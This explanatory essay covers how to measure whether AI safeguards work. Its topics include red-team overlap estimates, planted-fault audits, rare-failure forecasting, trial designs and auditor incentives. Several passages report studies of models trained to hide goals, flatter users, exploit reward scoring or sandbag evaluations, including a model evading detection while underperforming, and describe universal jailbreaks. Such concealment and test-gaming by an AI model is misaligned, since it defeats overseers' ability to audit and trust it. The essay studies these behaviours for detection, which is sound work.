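Biologists estimate the size of an animal population they can't see all at once by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second group. The share of the second group with tags indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs.

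Two red teams can play the part of the two catches. Say that one team finds 40 failures and the other finds 50, working separately on the same system, and that 20 failures are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If that is typical, it found half of everything, so there are about 100 failures in all:

estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

Together the teams found 70 different failures (40 + 50 − 20). About 30 remain unfound, and coverage is about 70%.

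The calculation assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, or at least that the failures one team finds easily aren't especially easy for the other. But red teams read the same papers and try the same tricks, so they tend to find the same failures. In the next example, each team finds 80% of the easy failures and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Failures that exist | Found by each team | Found by both |
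|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 33 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 33, or about 76 failures. The teams have found 67 between them, so they would conclude that nine remain, when 83 actually do. The estimate would miss still more if neither team could find some of the failures, for example because they occur only in a language that none of the testers speaks.

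More red teams can still miss failures if they all work in the same way. With many samples, statisticians can estimate the minimum number of failures still unseen as f₁² ÷ 2f₂, where f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. If 30 were found once and 15 twice, the estimate is at least 30 more. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses a formula of this type, warns that the estimate errs low and covers only what the same sampling process could still have drawn.

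The formula can also overestimate the total number of failures. If a company tells one firm to attack the biology safeguards and another to attack the cybersecurity ones, their lists will barely overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each failure has a similar effect, because testers have no reason to submit duplicates.

To use the method, a company would need to give two teams the same frozen version of its system and agree on what counts as one failure. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts it would then need to record: defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. OpenAI's description of its four firms' work doesn't include these counts. OpenAI was also improving the safeguards during testing, which is sensible if the aim is to repair them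 but means that later testers can't rediscover what earlier ones found. Because the testers share methods, the result should probably be read as a minimum. Even so, an estimate of at least 30 unfound failures would be more useful to a reader than the number of hours spent testing.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

Engineers can also measure coverage by planting a known number of faults in the system before testing. If they plant 20 and testers find 15, the testers' coverage of planted faults is 75%. If the testers also find 30 natural faults, and natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the system had about 40 natural faults and about 10 remain unfound.

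In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. This was encouraging for the audit methods, but it doesn't show that they find 75% of faults, because there was only one fault to find. With only four teams, the result is also compatible with a team success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

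In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Averaged over the tools it could use, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively mild training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had tougher training against confessing. The investigator and the list of behaviours were the same for both groups, which suggests that much of an auditor's apparent skill depends on how researchers chose to plant the behaviour.

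If a test contains only faulty models, a team can also score well by suspecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included harmless decoys. One team prepared two models that deliberately did badly on some tests and three decoys with odd but innocent habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It caught one of the two underperforming models but also accused all three decoys. Counting only the underperforming models would give 50% coverage and leave out those false accusations. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

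Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces inside it that researchers can read, while a fault that developed gradually throughout training might not leave any. Auditors in a test with planted faults also know that there is something to find, which real auditors don't. But planted faults may be harder to find because someone trained the model to hide them. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that underperformed for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, though it might also resist investigation in ways that their models could not.

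Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, so a detection rate for planted faults doesn't carry over directly to natural ones. A low rate is more informative, because auditors who miss most of the faults their colleagues plant have little basis for saying that no others exist. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar warning sign in a current model, GPT-6 Astra, which managed to underperform on evaluations without getting caught when the company's researchers pushed it to. The company calls these findings largely adversarial and reports that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor.

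Natural faults discovered after release offer a fairer test, because nobody designed them. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that their automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common fault. But developers could run the same check on every fault they discover late, and over a few years they would have a detection rate for natural faults, at least for those that somebody eventually noticed.

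### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers who know what kind of failure they are worried about can sometimes estimate how often it happens without waiting to see it. A model that refuses a request once may, by chance, answer it on the thousandth try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer to each. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

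Ten thousand tries per question is expensive, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model internally to make it less safe, collected its answers, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes this answer ÷ probability that the altered model writes it

The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. For instance, if the altered model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000 tries, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 200 × (1/2,000) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A thousand tries with the original model would probably have produced no harmful answers.

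Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched the 10,000-try results with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They also found that innocent rewording could change the rate for a request by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed that problem by studying how risk grows as people try more wordings. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for each of a few hundred requests. They then plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme values often fall in a line, fitted a line to them and extended it. The invented figures below show the pattern this method relies on.

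| Requests tried | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Each time the number of requests rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, taking the value from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, then to 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸. A developer who measured only the first two values could forecast the others.

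When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred one. But they never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their sample, and companies handle billions of requests. They also drew their test requests and their "real" ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failure. They mainly measured how likely the model was to write a specific harmful sentence or keyword, and ran only a smaller trial on harmful answers in general.

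Such methods get harder to check as failures get rarer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in tiny models whose true probabilities they knew. Some existing methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest events because their search never found an input that triggered one. Others tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing a method according to which error would be worse, and for a catastrophic risk that favours methods that overestimate.

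These techniques are improving quickly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building a second, less safe model. It samples from the original model and keeps shifting effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. But all these methods start from a definition of the failure, so they can show how rare a known problem is and can't reveal a kind of problem that nobody has defined.

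### Red-teaming as repair

Red-teamers could fairly reply that they never promised to prove a system safe. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Fixing a failure can be worthwhile however many others remain.

The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search is an example. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark while using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The attack therefore left the model's abilities almost intact, unlike the attacks on Claude Opus 4 described earlier. With the safeguards on, it succeeded 10% of the time at first, and after OpenAI had strengthened them it never succeeded. The comparison has a good baseline, because the attack was the same before and after the repair. (The rule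 of three still applies to the zero. If OpenAI had made 300 independent attempts, the true rate could be as high as 1%.)

How much that repair is worth depends on how general it is. If it blocks only one wording, an attacker can rephrase. Developers can learn something about how general it is, without knowing how many failures exist, by returning the repaired system to equally skilled testers with the same access and timing how long they take to break it again. If the time rises from six hours to sixty and then to six hundred, the repairs are making attacks much harder. If it stays at a few hours, either the repairs are too narrow or a great many failures remain. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 looks more like the second pattern, although OpenAI has not published the times for each round.

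Old discoveries also remain useful. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against the jailbreaks found in earlier versions, which guards against reintroducing a weakness it had already fixed. But testers can waste effort. Jones and colleagues note that a search designed to provoke a failure may find one so rare that it would never occur in practice. Rarity matters less for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can run the same kind of search.

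Red-teaming is much better at disproving that a system is safe than at supporting it. AISI needed only one working jailbreak in each round to show that GPT-5.6's safeguards could still fail, but 700,000 hours of automated searching could not have shown that they wouldn't. If testers keep breaking a system within hours, the company has good reason to delay the release or limit access, even though it can't tell how many failures are left.

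## Study designs that make the comparison credible

A company needs a baseline to show that a safeguard reduces harm, whereas one working jailbreak is enough to show that the safeguard can fail. If the company plans the comparison before it introduces the safeguard, it can usually get a better baseline than a forecast or an expert's guess. The better comparisons require money, time or some exposure to harm, and none suits every kind of claim.

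### Training the model twice

To measure the effect of a decision made during training, such as leaving dangerous documents out of the training text, researchers have to train a second model that differs only in that decision. They can't switch the decision off and rerun the same prompt, as they could with a filter applied while the model is in use. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on unfiltered text with four models trained on text with documents related to biological threats removed. The strictest filter dropped any document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8% of the main training text. All five models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not do worse because of a smaller amount of training.

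| Test | Guessing | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, multiple choice | 25% | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% |
| Biology questions, answer choices hidden | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | | 56.1% | 55.5–57.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered models 9 to 12 points above it. With the choices hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. To check whether the filtered models scored lower merely because the filter had removed practice at multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on such questions. Both scores rose by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points.

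The unfiltered model shows what the filtered models would have learned without the filter, if a second training run on the same text would have produced much the same result. Training runs vary by chance because a number called the random seed determines the network's starting values and the order of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks on the finished models but trained only one model per filter setting. Each training run took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the project's computing contract cost $476,000.

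If results vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and researchers train *k* models of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ × √(2/k)

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an example from outside safety of how much scores can vary between training runs. Researchers trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2 points, and two identical recipes would differ by more than 6 points about a third of the time. The researchers estimated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect.

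Not every training set-up is so erratic. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small models and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. But chance does affect safety results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models based on 25 collections of text. For each collection, they took three models that other researchers had trained from scratch with different seeds, then gave each one the same safety training twice, changing only the seed. The text accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the finished models gave in to jailbreaks, the initial training run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%, so about half of the variation came from chance. These shares are rough (the first could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), and larger models may behave differently. Researchers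 who repeat only the safety training, which takes less compute, would miss the larger source of chance variation.

Chance also affects which attacks work. If testers collected the attacks that work best on an unprotected model, then tried them on a protected model from a separate training run, the protected model would look slightly safer even if the protection did nothing. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective tenth of prompts against one model worked about 7% less often on another model trained on the same text.

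Luck alone probably doesn't explain O'Brien and colleagues' results, because all four filtered models scored within 3 points of each other and at least 6 points below the unfiltered one. But all four comparisons rely on the same unfiltered model. If that model happened to score unusually high, all four exaggerate the effect. A second unfiltered model would therefore probably have been the most useful extra run.

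Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes much less compute to repeat than training from scratch. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending only on the random seed. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a safety method over three seeds and found that it cut a small model's sensitivity to prompt format from 23.8 to 11.9, with spreads of 2.4 and 1.0 respectively. A difference that large is hard to attribute to the seed. *SHARD* (2026) lacked the resources to retrain all its models, so it drew several answers from the same trained model instead and acknowledged that this was no substitute for retraining.

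Even well-repeated training runs measure an effect only at one stage and under particular tests. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage that contained the answer, so the filter would achieve less for a model connected to a search engine. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later showed that an unfiltered model could be made slower to retrain than a filtered one while keeping its answers intact, so missing knowledge may not fully explain that resistance. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers made image models safer by filtering their training pictures, but later fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe images even when all the new data were safe. A developer making a claim about a finished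 product therefore has to compare finished products.

### How many cases a trial needs

For claims about what happens in real use, the number of cases often decides whether a study is possible at all. Suppose a company randomly assigns conversations to run with or without a safeguard and counts how many lead to harm. Let p₁ be the rate of harm without the safeguard and p₂ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

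n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a fall from 10% to 5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

For a fall from 2 to 1 in 100,000,

n = 7.84 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million

| Harm without the safeguard | Harm with it | Cases in each group | Harms expected in the unprotected group |
|---|---|---|---|
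| 10% | 5% | 430 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 47 |
| 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 23.5 billion | 47 |

The last column hardly changes. A trial that can reliably detect a halving of harms needs about 47 harms in the unprotected group, however rare the harm is. A company could run such a trial for spam or petty fraud, but a trial for engineered pandemics would mean letting dozens of them happen. A safeguard that prevents 90% of harms needs only about 11 in the unprotected group (the formula is rough for numbers this small), which is still unacceptable when each harm is a catastrophe.

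Even moderately rare failures are hard to study. *SAGE* (2026) describes live trials of different versions of a mental health chatbot. The versions that won each round broke safety rules in at most 0.04% of messages. A trial would need about 118,000 messages in each group to detect a drop from 0.04% to 0.02%, and more if a few users accounted for most of the violations.

Researchers often count something more common than the harm itself that they expect to rise and fall with it. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to biology questions because they could not count weapons. A trial that uses such a proxy does not test whether the harm changes with it. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model dangerous questions, and 9,990 are curious while 10 mean to do harm. A filter stops 60% of the curious people but only one of the 10. The trial would correctly show that 60% fewer people got an answer,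 but the number of dangerous people who got one would have fallen by only 10%.

The choice of proxy can also change the size of the effect. On the full biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The strictest filter lowered the model's score on that test by 13 points, but by less than 9 after the researchers dropped 405 items that other models could get right without seeing the question.

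When a harm is common, a company can test whether blocked requests predict it, for example by checking whether accounts with more blocked requests later have more fraud victims. If the harm has never happened, the company can only assume that they do.

### Leaving a small group unprotected

A holdout is a small group, ideally chosen at random, that goes without a measure after everyone else has it. According to *Integrity holdouts*, Meta leaves a small share of rule-breaking posts in place for a limited time to measure what enforcement achieves. One version of the policy allows a delay of up to 7 days, and the version updated on March 9, 2026, allows up to 28. Meta never delays action on severe violations, such as images of child exploitation.

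A random holdout shows what happens without the safeguard in the same weeks, on the same service and with the same attackers. No other design comes as close to the counterfactual for real use. A holdout adds little to the running costs of a company that already operates the service, but its main drawback is the harm that happens in the unprotected group.

The comparison assumes that what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) note that a post left up can harm other people, and that malicious users could exploit the randomization to get harmful posts through. The safeguard looks less effective than it is if harm spreads into the protected group, and more effective if attackers move to unprotected accounts. Suppose each group has 100 attackers who would all succeed without the filter. The filter stops 50 in the protected group, but 30 of them open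 accounts in the other group and succeed there. The company would count 50 successes in the protected group and 130 in the other, and conclude that the filter prevented 80. If every account had been protected, the filter would have prevented 50 in each group.

A second layer of randomization can detect such spillovers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial of a medical chatbot with 179 physicians. Researchers randomly chose 117 physicians and gave the chatbot to about half of their patients, also chosen at random. The other 62 physicians had no patients with access. If patients without the chatbot fare differently when their physician also sees patients who have it, the chatbot must be affecting them indirectly. An AI company could randomize whole organizations first and then the people within some of them, though this design would need more participants.

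### Releasing a safeguard in stages

Many companies release new features to a few places at a time, which creates a temporary comparison group. Suppose a company switches on a safeguard in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between February and April, harmful answers per million conversations fall from 40 to 25 in Canada and from 30 to 27 in Australia. Then

effect = (25 − 40) − (27 − 30) = −12

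This method, called difference-in-differences, uses Australia's change to estimate how Canada would have changed without the safeguard, so the two countries can start at different levels. Comparing only the April figures would have put the effect at −2.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that harm in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. Analysts can check whether the figures moved together in earlier months, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption would probably fail if the company had started with Canada because abuse had just surged there, since surges often fade on their own. It would also fail if Canadian attackers switched to Australian accounts. If that pushed Australia's April figure up to 32, the estimated effect would grow from −12 to −17.

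Australia is no longer an untreated comparison once it gets the safeguard in June. An analyst might then use Canada as the baseline for Australia's release, but that works only if the safeguard's effect in Canada has stopped changing. If harm there is still falling each month because of the safeguard, the Australian release will look less effective than it is.

Outsiders who can't run an experiment can use a difference-in-differences design. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) studied a 2022 Google rule that required apps in its Play Store to remove violent threats and misinformation more strictly. The rule affected three similar social media platforms to different degrees, and McRae used an extended version of the design that compares one difference-in-differences with another. The data cost far less than a trial would, but with only three platforms, some other event at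 one of them could easily be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

If a company randomizes the order of release, it doesn't have to assume parallel trends, and it has a randomized experiment until the release is complete. Randomizing thousands of customers is much better than randomizing two countries, because chance differences between the groups even out when there are many customers.

### When withholding protection is defensible

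Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* that TikTok excluded about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. An internal review found that 73% of the more than 7,500 videos he watched in his last two weeks had themes of sadness or personal struggle. Two US senators accused the company of having "knowingly withheld a critical safety measure".

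Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that the test included about 15 million US users and that TikTok wanted to learn whether the change reduced time spent on the platform. TikTok denies that its tests make the service less safe for participants. Nobody can know what the change would have done for one boy, but the company built it because it expected it to protect people like him. Testing whether a protection reduces engagement is also much harder to justify than testing whether it works.

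Withholding a safeguard at random is easiest to justify when some users would have to wait for it anyway. Companies release software gradually to catch faults, and they may lack the computing power to protect everyone at once. If a safeguard will take six weeks to reach all users, choosing the order by lottery gives the company a control group without lengthening the average wait. The users who get it first may not be better off, since a new filter can refuse a nurse's legitimate question about overdoses.

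This argument fails if a company could protect everyone immediately, because a month's wait is then avoidable and exists only for the study. Meta's longer limit should reveal slower effects, but it also leaves harmful posts up for longer, and the company needs a separate justification for the extra weeks.

A lottery also assigns protection without regard to need. If a company knows that teenagers face the greatest danger, it should protect them first and randomize among adults, even though it would learn less about teenagers. The people at risk may not be users, such as someone who loses their savings to an AI-assisted scam and never accepted the chatbot's terms of service. For catastrophic misuse, even a short gap in protection may do more harm than any study could justify, particularly since an attacker who hears about the lottery can keep opening accounts until one is assigned to the unprotected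 group.

For the most dangerous requests, a company can withhold the answer from every user but still have the model write it internally, without the filter. This shows what the filter blocked, though not what the user would have done with it. For less severe harms, the company can compare a new safeguard with the old one, so that every user has some protection.

### Checking the substitutes against an experiment

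When evaluators cannot randomize, they build a comparison group from people or places that did not receive the measure, as forest evaluators did with matching and synthetic control. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested such methods on a US job training programme that had admitted applicants at random. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his test and the four decades of debate that followed.

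In the experiment, training raised later annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. Many of the new estimates were large and negative, which would have led a policymaker to conclude that training made people poorer. The estimates also varied widely, and the usual tests of fit did not show which ones to trust. The survey groups were a poor match even before the training, since the men in them had earned $14,000 to $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the programme.

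In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results, with estimates close to the experimental one, after discarding survey members who did not resemble the trainees and matching the rest. But they used only the 62% of LaLonde's male trainees who had an extra year of earnings records, and the method did not succeed on his full sample of men.

Imbens and Xu tried ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. When they drew the comparison group from one survey and removed people who matched poorly, the estimates clustered around the experimental result of $1,911. With another survey, all the estimates were negative, while the experimental result for the matched sample was $306, although the uncertainty was wide enough that chance could explain the gap. The methods largely agreed in both cases, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they used the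 same comparison group and measured characteristics, so any hidden differences between the groups would affect all ten estimates.

AI companies can overstate a safeguard's effect if they compare customers who chose to turn it on with customers who did not. Careful customers are more likely to turn it on and would probably have had fewer incidents anyway.

### Outcomes that should not change

A placebo test applies the same comparison to an outcome the measure could not have affected. If it finds an effect, the comparison is biased. In the LaLonde data, the placebo outcome is earnings in 1975, before the training took place. With the experimental control group, the apparent effect was close to zero. With the survey groups, Imbens and Xu got large negative estimates every time, even from the survey that had reproduced the experimental result. That survey's match with the experiment may therefore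 have been partly luck, and without the experiment, the placebo test would have been the only sign of bias.

Placebo tests take little extra work because they mostly reuse data the evaluator already has. For example, a new filter on biology should not reduce requests for help with stolen passwords. If dangerous biology requests and password requests both fall by 20%, something else probably happened, such as a wave of account bans. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hidden difference may affect dangerous biology requests but not password requests.

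The general knowledge tests in the study by O'Brien and colleagues can serve the same purpose. Their average score barely changed, which is reassuring. But on one test, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, one filtered model scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered one, a difference about as large as the fall in the multiple-choice biology scores. The filter may have changed the mix of text in a way that helped, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Several runs of each kind would distinguish these explanations.

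### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

An evaluator who measures 20 unrelated outcomes and tests each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect when the safeguard does nothing (1 − 0.95²⁰). Pre-registration limits this risk by having researchers publish their main outcome, comparison and method of analysis before they see the data. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend it in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) and ask researchers to report every departure from the plan. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, has an appendix for such departures.

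Kelly and colleagues also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005 instead of 0.05. With 20 outcomes, this lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 10%. But to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, each group would need about 730 cases instead of 430.

Pre-registration stops a company from picking a flattering baseline after it sees the results, but the company can still pick one beforehand. Developers of forest carbon projects wrote down their baselines in advance, and auditors approved them, but many of those baselines greatly overestimated how much forest would be lost without the project.

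### Reporting every defensible baseline

If experts could reasonably choose among several baselines, a company should report its result under each. Suppose a service records 40 harms after it introduces a safeguard, and would have recorded 45, 60 or 100 without it, depending on which of three defensible baselines the company uses. The safeguard then prevented 5, 20 or 60 harms. All three figures support the claim that it helps, but if it is worth using only when it prevents at least 10 harms, the decision depends on the baseline. Reporting all three results lets readers see that they would have to accept a baseline of 60 or 100 to justify the safeguard.

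This usually requires only more analysis, and evidence from reanalysed studies suggests it is worth doing. Kelly and colleagues cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent researchers reanalysed published studies. Their conclusions matched the original in 74% of cases, but only 34% of their estimates came close to the original figure. The direction of an effect found in a single analysis therefore deserves more trust than its estimated size.

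A company that reports a range of effects across several baselines can abuse the method by choosing flattering ones, so it should fix the list in advance and include the least favourable baseline that a competent critic would propose. Even an honest range is not a confidence interval, because the true counterfactual can lie outside all the baselines that seemed reasonable. With LaLonde's data, every method that Imbens and Xu applied to one matched sample gave a negative estimate, although the experiment had given a positive one.

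### Which design suits which claim

The table includes two designs covered earlier, uplift trials for claims about what people can do with a model and planted faults for claims about what testers have missed.

| Claim | Strongest feasible design | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out of training made a model less dangerous | Several full training runs with the data and several without | Test scores reflect real danger |
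| A filter stops harmful answers | The same model and prompts with the filter on and off | Test attacks resemble real ones |
| A safeguard reduces a common harm in use | Release in random order, or a short random holdout | Attackers and harm do not move between groups |
| A law or industry rule reduced harm | Difference-in-differences with placebo tests | Affected and unaffected companies would have changed alike |
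| A model gives people little dangerous help | An uplift trial with a control group | Participants resemble the people of concern |
| Testers have found most of the failures | Planted faults, and overlap between independent teams | Natural faults are about as easy to find as planted ones |
| A safeguard prevents catastrophes | A randomized test on a common proxy, reported under every defensible baseline | The catastrophe falls when the proxy does |

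## Who sets the baseline and who checks it

Under any of those designs, someone still has to decide which attacks to test, which earlier model to compare with, and other such details. If a company makes these choices itself and gains from a large effect, it can pick the most flattering of several sound methods, as forest developers could.

Suppose a forest would lose 100 hectares without a project and loses 80 with it, so the true saving is 20. The developer can forecast the loss without the project in several ways. Each is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 20 hectares. The developer tries a few and submits the highest forecast.

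| Methods tried | Average of the highest baseline (ha) | Average claimed saving (ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 111 | 31 |
| 5 | 123 | 43 |
| 10 | 131 | 51 |

The figures hold only if the methods' errors are independent, and the excess would be smaller if the methods shared data. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer applied the chosen method correctly would approve all of these claims.

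### Auditors and their customers

In carbon markets, the developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Cynthia Giles, a former US environmental official, and the law professor Cary Coglianese examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to be seriously over-credited. The projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had worked on at least one of them. REDD-Monitor reproduces Giles and Coglianese's replies to critics in *Caveat emptor*.

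Giles and Coglianese picked projects they already knew to be bad, so this count is not an error rate. With 305 audits shared among 33 firms, most of the busy firms would probably appear at least once. The count rules out a few careless firms as the cause of the problems, but it can't show that the payment arrangement caused them, because there was no comparison group of projects whose auditors were paid differently.

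The auditors' trade association replied that its members check whether projects follow the rules, and that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". The operator is Verra, which earns more when it issues more credits. The developer picks the baseline, the auditor confirms that the rules allow it, and Verra relies on the audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had the comparison group that Giles and Coglianese lacked. The Indian state of Gujarat required its dirtier factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, factories reported paying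 about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical factory in the study cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
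- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The repeat readings showed that auditors under the old system underreported pollution. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points, which the new system cut to about 5 points.

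Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories they were assigned to than at factories that had hired them. This is good evidence that the reports depended on the incentives and not just on the honesty of the firms that signed up.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

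Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every factory in the new system got it at the same time.

Even if only a fifth of auditors' readings are checked, an auditor who invents many of them is unlikely to escape every check. An auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance that it won't be checked. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents ten has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be checked.

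Nobody can measure the forest loss that would have occurred without a carbon-credit project, whereas engineers can measure a chimney's emissions again. A registry could partly address this by giving evaluators some sites without projects, where the later loss is known, and not telling them which sites those are. It could then base evaluators' pay on their accuracy at those sites. AI auditors could face a similar test with planted faults.

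### Taking the baseline away from the developer

Verra published VM0048, its replacement rules for forest projects, in November 2023. The rules remove many of the choices that had inflated the old baselines. Verra hires data providers to measure past forest loss across a whole region, and a standard risk map divides the expected loss among places within it. The developer no longer picks a reference area or a curve. The baseline also expires after six years instead of ten.

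A baseline taken from a risk map is still a forecast, and the developer still chooses where to put the project. Suppose the map places two kinds of forest in one risk class and predicts that both will lose 1% a year. One kind would really lose 0.2% and the other 1.8%, so the baseline is correct on average. A developer who can tell them apart could enrol only the safer kind, do nothing, and claim a saving of 0.8% a year. Local knowledge, which certifiers say developers use to find the most threatened forest, can also help them find the least threatened, where credits are easiest to earn.

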